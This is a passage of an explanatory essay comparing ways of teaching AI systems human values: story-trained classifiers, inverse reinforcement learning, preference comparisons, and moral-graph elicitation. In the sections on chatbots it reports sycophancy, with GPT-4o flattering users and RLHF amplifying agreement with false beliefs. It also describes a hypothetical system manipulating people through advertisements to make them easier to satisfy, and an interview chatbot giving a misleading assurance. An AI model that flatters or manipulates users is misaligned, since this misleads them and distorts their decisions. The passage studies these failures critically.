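These results show that a classifier trained on stories can change an agent's behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the agents had learned to behave well. Averaged over the three descriptions, the classifier rated "annoy teammates" as more proper than "go south", and rated shooting the robbers slightly higher than persuading them to surrender. When the researchers reworded the action descriptions for one of the multiplying agents and changed nothing else, its behaviour went from mostly peaceful to a mixture of peaceful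 and violent.

The measure of good behaviour is also doubtful. In Playground World, two of the agents spent about 40 per cent of their counted actions on behaviour the researchers classed as normative, or in line with norms. But the researchers defined normative behaviour as any action that the task did not require and that did not make the task fail. Taken literally, this definition includes annoying a teammate, which the classifier rated favourably.

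Al Nahian and colleagues warned against using such models to judge real-world conduct. They also pointed out that reversing the output of the comic-strip classifier would produce an agent that prefers bad behaviour.

### From good and bad to reasons

Labelling all behaviour as proper or improper leaves out the reason for the judgement. A boy who shouts in a library may be breaking a rule or disturbing the readers, and only the first reason still applies when the library is empty. An agent that has learned only that the shouting was wrong cannot tell which reason made it wrong.

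Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, tried to add the reasons by asking crowd workers which social principle each comic from the strip upheld or violated. The researchers sorted the answers for 772 comics into 13 categories, such as humility, patience and caution. The better of their two programs identified the principle in new comics 32 per cent of the time. Other crowd workers, choosing from the same 13 principles, agreed with the recorded answer 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for random guessing.

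The comparison favors the program, which had trained on 617 labelled examples while the people had seen none, and the people judged only one comic for each principle. Still, their low score indicates that people can fairly easily say that Goofus has behaved badly but find it much harder to agree on what was bad about it. More detailed labels therefore bring more disagreement into the library, and a program trained on them may learn one group's way of describing behavior.

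In the 2025 corpus paper, Al Nahian and colleagues raised the same problem, calling the division into good and bad "a rather coarse representation of societal values". Slides on the project, *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)*, list "Black and White Morality" as an issue. In one comic that was difficult for their classifiers, a boy says, "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry". Much as in the story of the cherry tree, the boy did something bad and then did the right thing by admitting it, so neither label covers the whole panel.

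The researchers first asked 150 crowd workers to pick the principles behind 400 examples from a list of 27. Agreement was only moderate, because people often chose different principles for the same scene. The researchers considered this variety an obstacle to training, so they used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o instead. They gave it a description of the scene and the action, told it whether the action followed or violated a norm, and asked for the two most relevant principles. They ran each example five times and kept the most frequent answers.

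People who reviewed 100 of the results accepted at least one of the two principles in 93 per cent of cases and both in 61 per cent. But accepting a reasonable suggestion is easier than independently choosing the same principle from a list of 27. The new labels are more consistent than the crowd workers', partly because they come from a single model. If the workers disagreed because they care about different things, the switch to GPT-4o removed information about people's values along with the noise.

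### What language models have changed

Quixote needed a chain of separate techniques to learn that a robber enters the bank before leaving it, and that showing a gun is different from seeing a teller. A current language model can put the events in order and match them to a list of actions when simply asked. Much of the early agents' strange behavior came from misreading stories, a problem that better models have largely removed.

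Language models also appear to represent something about how stories work in general. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) describes training language models to retell stories, with rewards based on literary critic Tzvetan Todorov's theory of narrative. The training improved their performance. The researchers infer that the models already had some representation of what makes a text a story, since rewards based on an arbitrary measure would probably not have helped. This is plausible but not conclusive, because training can also teach a model something new. The researchers add that agreement between judgements of stories was only fair to moderate, and that Todorov's theory does not capture everything that makes a story good.

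Researchers have also changed how they use the stories. In 2019, Frazier and colleagues used a comic strip to teach BERT which behaviour was proper. Six years later, a language model was explaining the behaviour in the same strip. In one example from the slides, the model says that the character Gallant respects a friend's feelings by rearranging their plans without complaint. But the researchers had already told the model which actions complied with a norm, so this did not test whether it could judge them unaided.

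A modern model would not mistake annoying a teammate for good manners, and it could describe a customer's difficulty in detail. But in Clerk World it would still need some way to decide how many forms to leave unstamped in order to help. Al Nahian and colleagues noted that a designer can adjust this by scaling the classifier's output up or down. The comic strip doesn't indicate the correct setting, because it never shows Gallant weighing a stranger's problem against a quota. The researchers also did not ask any customers or postmasters what they would prefer.

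## The case for learning from people's choices

If a machine is going to act for particular people, those people are the obvious source of evidence about what they want, which is the appeal of preference-based value learning. They may disagree with their culture's stories. Many fairy tales end with a wedding, for example, but someone who intends to stay single can say so. People may also change their minds. Unlike a folktale, they can answer follow-up questions and correct a machine that has misunderstood them.

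Choices can also reveal the tacit values that Riedl and Harrison hoped to find in stories. Few people could define tact, but most can pick the more tactful of two condolence letters. People also have to live with their choices, whereas a storyteller may only be trying to write a good ending.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary training starts with a reward function and produces behaviour that scores well. If a commuter walks past two cafés every morning to reach a third, the algorithm searches for a reward that makes the extra walk worthwhile, such as a high value on the third café's coffee.

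The simplest versions assume that people always choose what is best for them. Most current ones allow for mistakes, using a formula that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the most common model of choice in the field:

$$P(c)\propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that someone makes the choice $c$, and $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is how much they can expect to value the result. $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose well. When it is zero, they choose at random, and when it is very large, they almost always take the best option. When $\beta$ is 1, a person is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an option as an alternative worth one unit less.

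A robot could learn someone's reward function in this way and then follow it, but *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in that plan. The first is that a robot that learned from people who want coffee in the morning would want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward instead of adopting it as its own. The second is that someone making coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

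### A game in which the robot has to ask

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the problem as a two-player game. The human knows the reward function and the robot does not, but both score points according to it. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the human wants and the human a reason to teach it.

In their example, a woman and a robot make office supplies. She values a paperclip at $\theta$, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple at $1-\theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

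Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thought only of her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes she is thinking only of her own turn can infer from the two staples only that $\theta$ is below 0.5. If it began with no idea of her tastes, its best estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. But if she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn and gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

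Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task, with 500 random sets of preferences. The robot did better after demonstrations meant to teach it than after ones that simply went for the highest reward. It learned most when it modelled the human as somewhat imperfect. A robot that models the human as random learns nothing from watching, and one that models the human as perfect cannot tell apart the many preferences that lead to the same best route. The humans were simulated too, so the experiment does not show that real people teach this well. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later presented a faster way to solve such games that also does not require assuming the human is rational.

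This version best fits the promise of the approach, because the robot stays unsure and has a reason to ask. However, the game assumes the human knows her own reward function and that it never changes. The best solutions also require her and the robot to agree beforehand on what her actions mean, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible with real people.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

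Chatbot developers later adopted a method that requires much less of people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game. For each pair, they chose the better clip, called the two equal or said they could not compare them. A program fitted a reward function to their answers while the agent trained on the current version of that function. Christiano and colleagues describe this as the special case of the cooperative game in which the human can act only by stating preferences.

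Raters only need to recognise good behaviour, so they can teach things they could not do themselves. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. The contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair of video clips, and they judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did.

The fitting uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952. Each option gets a score $r$, and the gap between two scores determines how often people should prefer one to the other:

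$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Chess ratings work in the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

Suppose ten people compare two chatbot replies, and eight prefer reply A to reply B. The program finds the gap between the replies' scores that makes these answers most likely, by minimising the loss $-8\ln P-2\ln(1-P)$, where $P$ is the predicted share of people who prefer A.

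| Gap between the scores | Predicted share preferring A | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.93 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 5.00 |
| 3 | 95% | 6.49 |

The best-fitting gap between A and B is 1.39, which reproduces the eight out of ten people who preferred A. If ten more people compare B with a third reply, C, and six prefer B, the best-fitting gap between B and C is 0.41. Only the gaps matter, so we can give C a score of 0, which puts B at 0.41 and A at 1.79. The model then predicts that 86 per cent of people would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them. In practice a neural network calculates the scores, so it can also score replies that no one has read.

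A single score also leaves out who disagrees and how strongly. In the example, eight votes out of ten could mean that everyone mildly prefers A, or that eight people like it and two find it cruel. The fitted reward is the same in both cases. A method meant to respect people who differ from their culture can therefore end up training on the average rater's preferences.

Researchers rarely say who the raters represent. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, 79 per cent never defined values, and 91 per cent named no particular group whose values the system should follow. The sample was drawn from papers citing four well-known works, mostly on training with human feedback, which partly explains the first figure. The last is harder to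 excuse, since researchers who use human feedback ought to be able to say whose feedback it is. Some of the papers replaced human raters with language models that imitate them, which gives up the main advantage of learning from people's choices.

### The same behaviour, two opposite wants

All these methods assume that people mostly choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a machine could learn without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, combined with a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

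Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they show their cards. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob's affection, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. These two desires give her opposite goals in this hand, but both lead her to call.

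Someone who saw Alice play when she already knew Bob's cards could probably tell which explanation was right. But the general result holds no matter how long anyone watches, because a pair of explanations like the following fits every hand she will ever play.

| What Alice wants | How she chooses | What she does with a strong hand |
|---|---|---|
| To win money | She takes the action that best achieves what she wants | Calls |
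| To lose money | She takes the action that worst achieves what she wants | Calls |

The second explanation is absurd, but we can't easily reject it by preferring a simpler one, which is the usual way to dismiss an absurd theory. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the first Alice into the second takes only two minus signs, one on her wants and one on her planning, so the two programs are almost equally long.

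Preferring simple explanations may even lead us to bad ones. One of the shortest is that Alice wants nothing and follows fixed rules. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment and never makes a mistake. A realistic explanation has to specify all her biases and how strong each one is. For example, irrelevant numbers can sway what people will pay, and they seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the realistic explanation longer, but they do not prove it. Their result also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer is the shortest program.

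Learning from people's choices is hard in practice when two readings of a choice are both plausible. Obvious mistakes, such as concluding that poker players want to lose, are unlikely. But consider a man who says he wants to give up smoking and buys cigarettes every day. He may want to smoke and find it awkward to admit, or he may want to stop and keep failing. An AI system might remind him to buy cigarettes under the first reading and hide them under the second.

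### Assumptions, better evidence and questions

Every day, people work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a sensible decision. They argue that observation alone could not have taught people these assumptions. A machine would need them too.

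The formula with $\beta$ is one of them. It rules out the Alice who wants to lose, because under it people choose better options more often than worse ones. But it treats mistakes as random, and the smoker makes the same one every day. A machine that relied on the formula would infer that he wants to smoke.

Researchers have tried giving machines a list of known biases, but as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, the list may leave out important ones. If the machine instead learns a person's biases along with their wants, the original ambiguity returns unless something limits which mistakes it considers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and brainpower. This seems the most promising of the three approaches, because it gives a reason to expect some mistakes and not others. For example, a hurried shopper will probably miss a discount in the small print,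 but is unlikely to pick the worst item in the shop on purpose. But Armstrong and Mindermann think such a theory would be extremely difficult to work out in practice.

The machine could also ask the smoker. But his answer is one more piece of behaviour, and someone with the opposite preference who always said the opposite of what they meant would give the same answer. Asking therefore requires the assumption that people usually mean what they say. Christiano and colleagues made a similar assumption, that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time and otherwise follow their preferences. It is much easier to believe that people are mostly sincere than that they mostly act in their own interests. The result therefore rules out only learning values from behaviour without any assumptions. Stories might supply some of those assumptions because they name motives, if narrated motives can be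 trusted.

A more worrying problem is that a machine can influence the choices it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, records that they buy the product and infers that they like it. In their model, a machine that is slightly uncertain about what a person wants can sometimes score higher by changing the person into someone easier to satisfy.

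### What comparisons have taught chatbots

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal.

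*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers felt a version of GPT‑4o was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users who tried it beforehand rated it well. OpenAI had found out what people preferred and acted on it, as preference-based value learning recommends. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company later said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

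Long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure. *PAWS* (2026) trains agents on human comparisons of short segments of behaviour because people cannot reliably compare long ones. Someone who approves of a reply today cannot know whether they will regret taking its advice months later.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a mild bias in the raters can become a strong one in the model. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training language models on human comparisons.) Suppose a user states something false, and 60 per cent of the time raters prefer a reply that agrees over one that corrects the mistake. The Bradley-Terry gap is then 0.41. Idealised training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{\beta g}$, where $g$ is the gap and $\beta$ now measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.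 If the model originally agreed half the time, it agrees 60 per cent of the time after training when $\beta$ is 1, and 88 per cent when $\beta$ is 5.

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues had publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies then increased flattery on those questions and reduced it on the others, so on most of the questions human feedback discouraged flattery. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief, but the developer then needs a reliable way to detect such agreement.

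More recent evidence complicates the idea that people simply like flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of people's choices between two replies. The researchers used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether agreement was appropriate, after checking that its grades matched people's judgements about 92 per cent of the time. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable reply and how often they preferred the less agreeable one. In the remaining pairs, the two replies were equally agreeable. The last column covers only wrong claims about morals or relationships, where agreement was out of place.

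| Collection | Who chose | Preferred the more agreeable reply | Preferred the less agreeable reply | Gap, in points | Gap on wrong moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers acting as users | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

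The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is reasonable. When users made correct factual claims, the gap was over 14 points in the first two collections, and it is fair for people to prefer responses that confirm what they got right. But a model trained on many such cases may still learn that agreement is generally rewarded.

The difference on moral claims may count against asking the people affected. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters are most biased when judging replies to their own messages, because they share any mistake in those messages. If so, the people who know most about what they want are also the most easily flattered. Chatbot Arena users, who rated replies to their own messages, rewarded undeserved agreement far more than Community Alignment contributors did. This is only suggestive, because the two collections differ in many other ways.

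Giving a model more information about the user can make it more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages designed to invite undue agreement. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised undue agreement by 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different user also raised it, so the models were not just adapting to the individual.

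Replacing human raters with a model does not remove the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model using an automated judge. The trained model's undue agreement was 3 points higher when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they played these down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect.

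Flattery from AI models can do harm. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now out of date. When a Reddit community had decided that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

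Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those who got the flattering one were 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends, though the experiment measured only their intentions and did not track whether they later apologised. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more, were keener to use it again and, according to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), rated its replies 9 per cent higher in quality. A company that trained on these ratings, or on how often users came back, would be training its model to give replies that prolong quarrels.

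In the preprint, the flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or their point of view. The advice affects that person too, but nobody asks them which reply they prefer. Learning from the people affected usually means learning from the product's users.

### A widow and her husband's phone

Suppose a widow asks an assistant to help her close the accounts of her husband, who died eight months ago. She still pays for his phone and calls it most evenings. The table compares what the assistant could learn from a story library and from the three methods in this section.

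| Method | Evidence it provides | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Story library | Mourners long to hear from the dead, and tales such as that of Orpheus show how badly this can end | Whether this widow wants to let go |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | She pays the bill and rings the number | Whether she wants to keep the phone line or cannot face cancelling it |
| The cooperative game | What she says when the assistant asks about the phone | Wishes that she has not recognised yet, or that will change |
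| Training on comparisons | Which replies to grieving people other users have liked | What she would have chosen, and how she will feel in a year |

An assistant guided by stories might gently encourage a grieving woman to move on, because mourners in so many stories have to. She may have already heard that advice from everyone she knows.

Her behaviour, like Alice's call, has two opposite explanations. She may want to keep the line open so she can ring it and hear her husband's voice on the greeting, or she may want it closed but dread the conversation with the phone company. An assistant that wrongly assumed the second could cancel the contract and delete the only recording she has.

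An assistant trained on comparisons would probably tell her warmly that there is no right way to grieve and that she can keep the phone for as long as she likes. This might be exactly what she needs. But if the calls were keeping her awake every night, raters would never have found out, and they would probably still have liked the reply.

Asking her is safer than any of these guesses, but the assistant has to know what to ask. She might say yes to "Shall I cancel the phone?" if she has forgotten that the greeting would be lost too. Russell's suggestion of starting with books and then learning from the individual looks strongest here. An assistant that knew from stories how much a dead person's voice can matter could ask whether she would like a copy of the greeting before she decides about the line. Her answer would settle what to do with the phone, but a yes or no would leave out her reasons.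 Some philosophers regard that omission as the deeper fault of relying on preferences.

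## The case for a structured account of values

Suppose the widow says she wants to keep the phone line. If she values her husband's voice, a recording of his greeting would do as well, and she might be glad to stop paying the bill. But if she values dialling his number in the evening, a recording would be no use to her. Her preference is the same in both cases, and the difference shows only when she has a new option.

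Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is a general weakness of relying on preferences. Mathematically, a preference only ranks two options, without recording why one comes first. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a system that stores only the preferences will do poorly on options that nobody has compared.

Those reasons usually involve what philosophers call thick concepts, such as health, humour or beauty, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. "Better" is a thin concept because it only evaluates. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model of a decision, a person judges the options by each concept separately, weighs the judgements against each other where possible, and then acts. Sometimes the weighing fails, as it may when someone has to choose between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may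 be unable to rank the two and still not regard them as equally good, but a single reward score must either rank them or treat them as equal.

Choices also reflect influences other than values, as *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out. Someone who puts work before family may make the same choices whether she is ambitious or afraid of her boss. Economists have tried to exclude some choices, such as those made under addiction. *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that deciding what to exclude requires a view about which influences are illegitimate, and that preferences cannot supply one.

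### Writing the values down

The obvious remedy is to state the values in words, as AI developers do in constitutions and lists of rules. Edelman and colleagues call this "values-as-text" when the text doesn't explain what a value is or how values relate to each other.

In one hypothetical case, a student asks a model instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. Helping could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without the answers. The instruction doesn't specify which, so the model may decide differently next time. Adding an instruction to "be safe" after something goes wrong may make the model refuse all medical advice. The model could ask the student what he wants, but it would still have no criterion for judging whether it had understood his values.

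They also object that a text can contain anything. People who are asked for their values often offer slogans. "Family Values" may stand for a considered view about child welfare or for loyalty to a party. If the text comes from a long conversation with an AI system, it may also contain the system's suggestions, which the user merely accepted.

### What a thick model adds

A thick model of value is a structured description of a value that says what it consists in and why it matters. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which limits how people can build sentences without dictating what they say. Under such a model, "acquiring wealth" might not count as a value, because people want money for other things. A rule might count as a norm only if some community follows it, or a value might count only if it holds up from many people's standpoints, as honesty tends to. A new value might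 also have to improve on an old one by addressing something the old one missed.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes three different values that are all called honesty: fitting one's claims to the evidence, speaking so that the listener isn't misled, and saying what feels true to oneself even when it is hard. The table shows how honesty might appear in each kind of record, and its last row paraphrases one of the paper's descriptions.

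| Kind of record | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Seven raters in ten chose the reply that admits a mistake |
| Values as text | "Be honest" |
| Labelled story | Washington confesses to cutting down the cherry tree; label: honesty |
| Thick model | When explaining something, look for precise wording, details that do justice to the topic, chances to admit what one doesn't know, and openings for the other person to speak |

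The label groups Washington's confession with other stories about honesty. A machine could not infer from the label alone which kind of honesty he was showing, or what he would have said if the truth had endangered someone else.

### Which complaints apply to a story library

The complaint about reasoning applies almost fully to a story library. Someone building the library might file the cherry tree story under honesty and a tale about a servant who lies to protect a fugitive under loyalty, but neither label would help a model advise a woman on whether to tell her dying father a painful truth. Stories do at least show someone acting on a value in a particular situation, which the instruction "be honest" does not. Edelman and colleagues exempt the law from their criticism because it has both precedents and procedures for interpreting them, whereas a story library has only something like the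 precedents.

The complaint about contamination applies too, since storytellers also had patrons and audiences to please.

However, a library's structure does prevent vagueness about plots. Two folklorists who file a tale under k27n agree that the in-laws set the suitor dangerous tasks, whereas two people who endorse "Family Values" can mean different things. Uther's rule on documentation keeps anyone from adding a slogan to the index as a new tale type. Readers can also trace an entry back to its sources, which is hard to do with a model's reading of "be helpful".

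Propp's functions are also a grammar, but they describe events, so they prevent vagueness only about the plot. Moral labels added to the plot are still vague. For example, crowd workers picked different principles for the same panel of *Goofus & Gallant*.

### From an interview to a moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues have built a thick model and tested it with members of the public. In their method, moral graph elicitation, they define a value by what someone pays attention to when choosing. For example, when you pick a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, you check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Checking that it is quiet reflects a value because intimacy is part of what you cherish about the friendship, whereas checking that it is open is just practical.

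The method starts with a chatbot interview, which ran on GPT-4 in the trial. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT and said what the answer should take into account. The questions were about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and the weapons the 6 January rioters used.

Many people begin with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot then asks what they look for when they make similar choices, or what good the rule protects. If that fails, it asks about a time when they lived by the value, or about someone they admire for it. So this method also uses stories, but unlike the teller of a folktale, the storyteller was usually there and can object if the listener draws the wrong moral.

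GPT-4 uses the answers to write a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant can revise the card. One card, "Igniting Curiosity", lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest. That is good advice for a teacher but difficult for a chatbot to follow in a typed conversation, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a person and for a language model may differ. A program then merges cards that direct attention to the same things.

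Next, to link the cards, GPT-4 writes a story about a fictional person who moves from one value to another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. Here, "wiser" means that the new value makes the old one unnecessary in that context, either by clarifying what the old one was about or by balancing it with something else that matters. In one story, a person who wanted to instil discipline realises that the aim was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better way to reach it. If most participants agree that the person became wiser, the graph gains a link from discipline to curiosity for that context.

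Finally, an algorithm ranks the values. Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Suppose 40 people judge that curiosity is wiser than discipline, and eight judge that some third value is wiser than curiosity. A simple count would put curiosity first, but PageRank passes curiosity's support along to the third value, which wins. A value that few people thought of can therefore rank first, provided that those who compare it with a popular one find it wiser. The method assumes that such judgements form a chain, an assumption that Klingefjord and colleagues say needs more research.

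### The trial with 500 Americans

OpenAI funded the trial, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. The 500 participants were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation, and half of them finished within 15 minutes. Ninety-seven per cent ended up with a card. The trial produced a graph of 85 values and 100 links.

About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 75 per cent said they had gained respect for the others. When participants were shown their own value between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89 per cent thought its position was fair. An appendix to the paper presents this last figure as evidence that people endorsed the wiser-rated value over their own, but they could have thought the ranking was fair without changing their minds.

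Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the values carry over to new situations. Participants saw a mixture of cards and chose the ones they thought wise to apply to their question. They chose cards written for that question 38.2 per cent of the time and cards written for the other questions 38.3 per cent of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the values generalise. But a program had picked the cards for their similarity to the participant's own value, which made the test easier. The result is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the cards are specific, because a card that suits abortion advice and homework equally well may not give much guidance on either.

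There is some evidence that the ranking gives weight to experience. In 60 of the interviews, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value among them, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, while its rank by simple vote count fell slightly. This is encouraging, but it is one value on one question, and only about 13 of the 60 interviews produced it.

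### An interview that went wrong

The paper includes a full interview with the participant whose first answer on abortion scored as the most ideological. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that the baby has a soul, and that an abortion would be murder. When asked for a difficult decision of her own, she recalled a time at college when she thought she was pregnant. She said she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She remembered how scared she had been and said her faith had since matured.

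The chatbot turned this into a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. She agreed, but only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card would not guide conversations with everyone, but she still said no. When it asked again about her own conversations with ChatGPT, she repeated "only with fellow Christians", and it thanked her for submitting her value.

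Klingefjord and colleagues present this interview as a success because it moved from a slogan to a value. But the card leaves out the unborn child, which was her main concern, and the one condition she insisted on. It also omits the frightened student, a detail that might have been the most useful to someone advising the girl. The chatbot's assurance was also misleading, because the exercise was meant to build a graph for everybody. A personal story is better evidence of what its teller wants than a folktale is, but a poor summary can lose that advantage.

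### Objections and replies

GPT-4's role also weakens the linking step. The researchers designed its stories to make each change of value look like a gain in wisdom, then asked people whether it was one. They found only one small cycle in the graph, a loop in which each value counts as wiser than the one before. They treat this as a sign of coherence among the participants, but some of that coherence may come from GPT-4, which determined how each story went. They acknowledge that the model could bias the results, and hope to replace the invented stories with real ones from users' conversations.

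The method is also slow. Producing one card and a few judgements takes 15 minutes. In that time, the contractors who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues could have made 180 to 300 comparisons.

A deeper objection is that the method depends on a theory of value, which Klingefjord and colleagues take largely from the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. Someone who believes that scripture settles the question of abortion will not accept that her view is a slogan and that her real value lies beneath it. Edelman and colleagues answer that they restrict only the form of values, not their content, but the interview suggests that the form can change the content. Their better reply is that nobody can avoid having a theory. The number of possible comparisons is infinite, so a researcher who wants to know whether someone values integrity must already know enough about integrity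 to ask about promises kept under pressure. This shows that preference methods also need a theory, but not that Taylor's is right.

Smart and colleagues also want thicker accounts of value, but they draw on anthropology, in which values take their meaning from a particular community and its circumstances. By their count, only 3 per cent of the 94 alignment papers they reviewed described values thickly, although their annotators agreed on what was thick or thin only 53 per cent of the time. A values card is thick in Edelman's sense because it has structure, but it may be rather thin by the anthropologists' standard because it separates the value from the life it came from. The trial covered only Americans, and Klingefjord and colleagues say they do not know how well the method would work in Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates.

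Some conflicts, particularly those about who holds power, have no wiser value that both sides could accept. Klingefjord and colleagues expect these conflicts to appear as cycles, and suggest falling back on voting or on separate models for different people.

The most practical objection is that little of this exists. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on a moral graph, though they were working on one. In December 2025, *Full-Stack Alignment* still used the 2024 trial as its case study and described thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The results so far cover only how participants felt and voted, not how a trained model behaves. In the forum thread *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*, a sympathetic reader was "a bit dubious" that the work would do much for AI alignment but found the graph interesting as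 a way for groups to reach agreement.

*Model Integrity and Character*, a 2026 follow-up from the Meaning Alignment Institute, the group behind the method, compares two documents that companies use. The institute prefers Anthropic's 84-page constitution, which describes Claude's character in detail, to OpenAI's long list of rules. The constitution is still prose, without cards or links, and *Full-Stack Alignment* had listed constitutional training among its examples of values-as-text. The institute's preference suggests that a text can gain much of what a thick model offers by explaining what its values involve and why they matter. If so, the same may be true of a story library whose editors add explanations to the labels, though the editors would first have to know what the characters and the storytellers cared about.

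## Whether archetypes and motifs are shared across cultures

Labelling stories by motive is slow, and editors disagree about the labels. If Jung was right that everyone is born with the same story patterns, a developer could save work by building one library of archetypes, and could expect it to suit a user in Lagos as well as one in Oslo. But if scholars invented the patterns to sort stories, a machine trained on the labels would learn mostly about scholars. The patterns may also be common because people learned them from one another, in which case they would suit some users better than others.

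In *Are archetypes transmitted more by culture than biology*, Roesler (2012) explains that Jungian therapists compare clients' dreams with myths because they assume every client has access to every archetype. But Roesler, himself a Jungian analyst, adds that all practising therapists have had clients in whom the healing images could not be activated.

### What Jung and Campbell claimed

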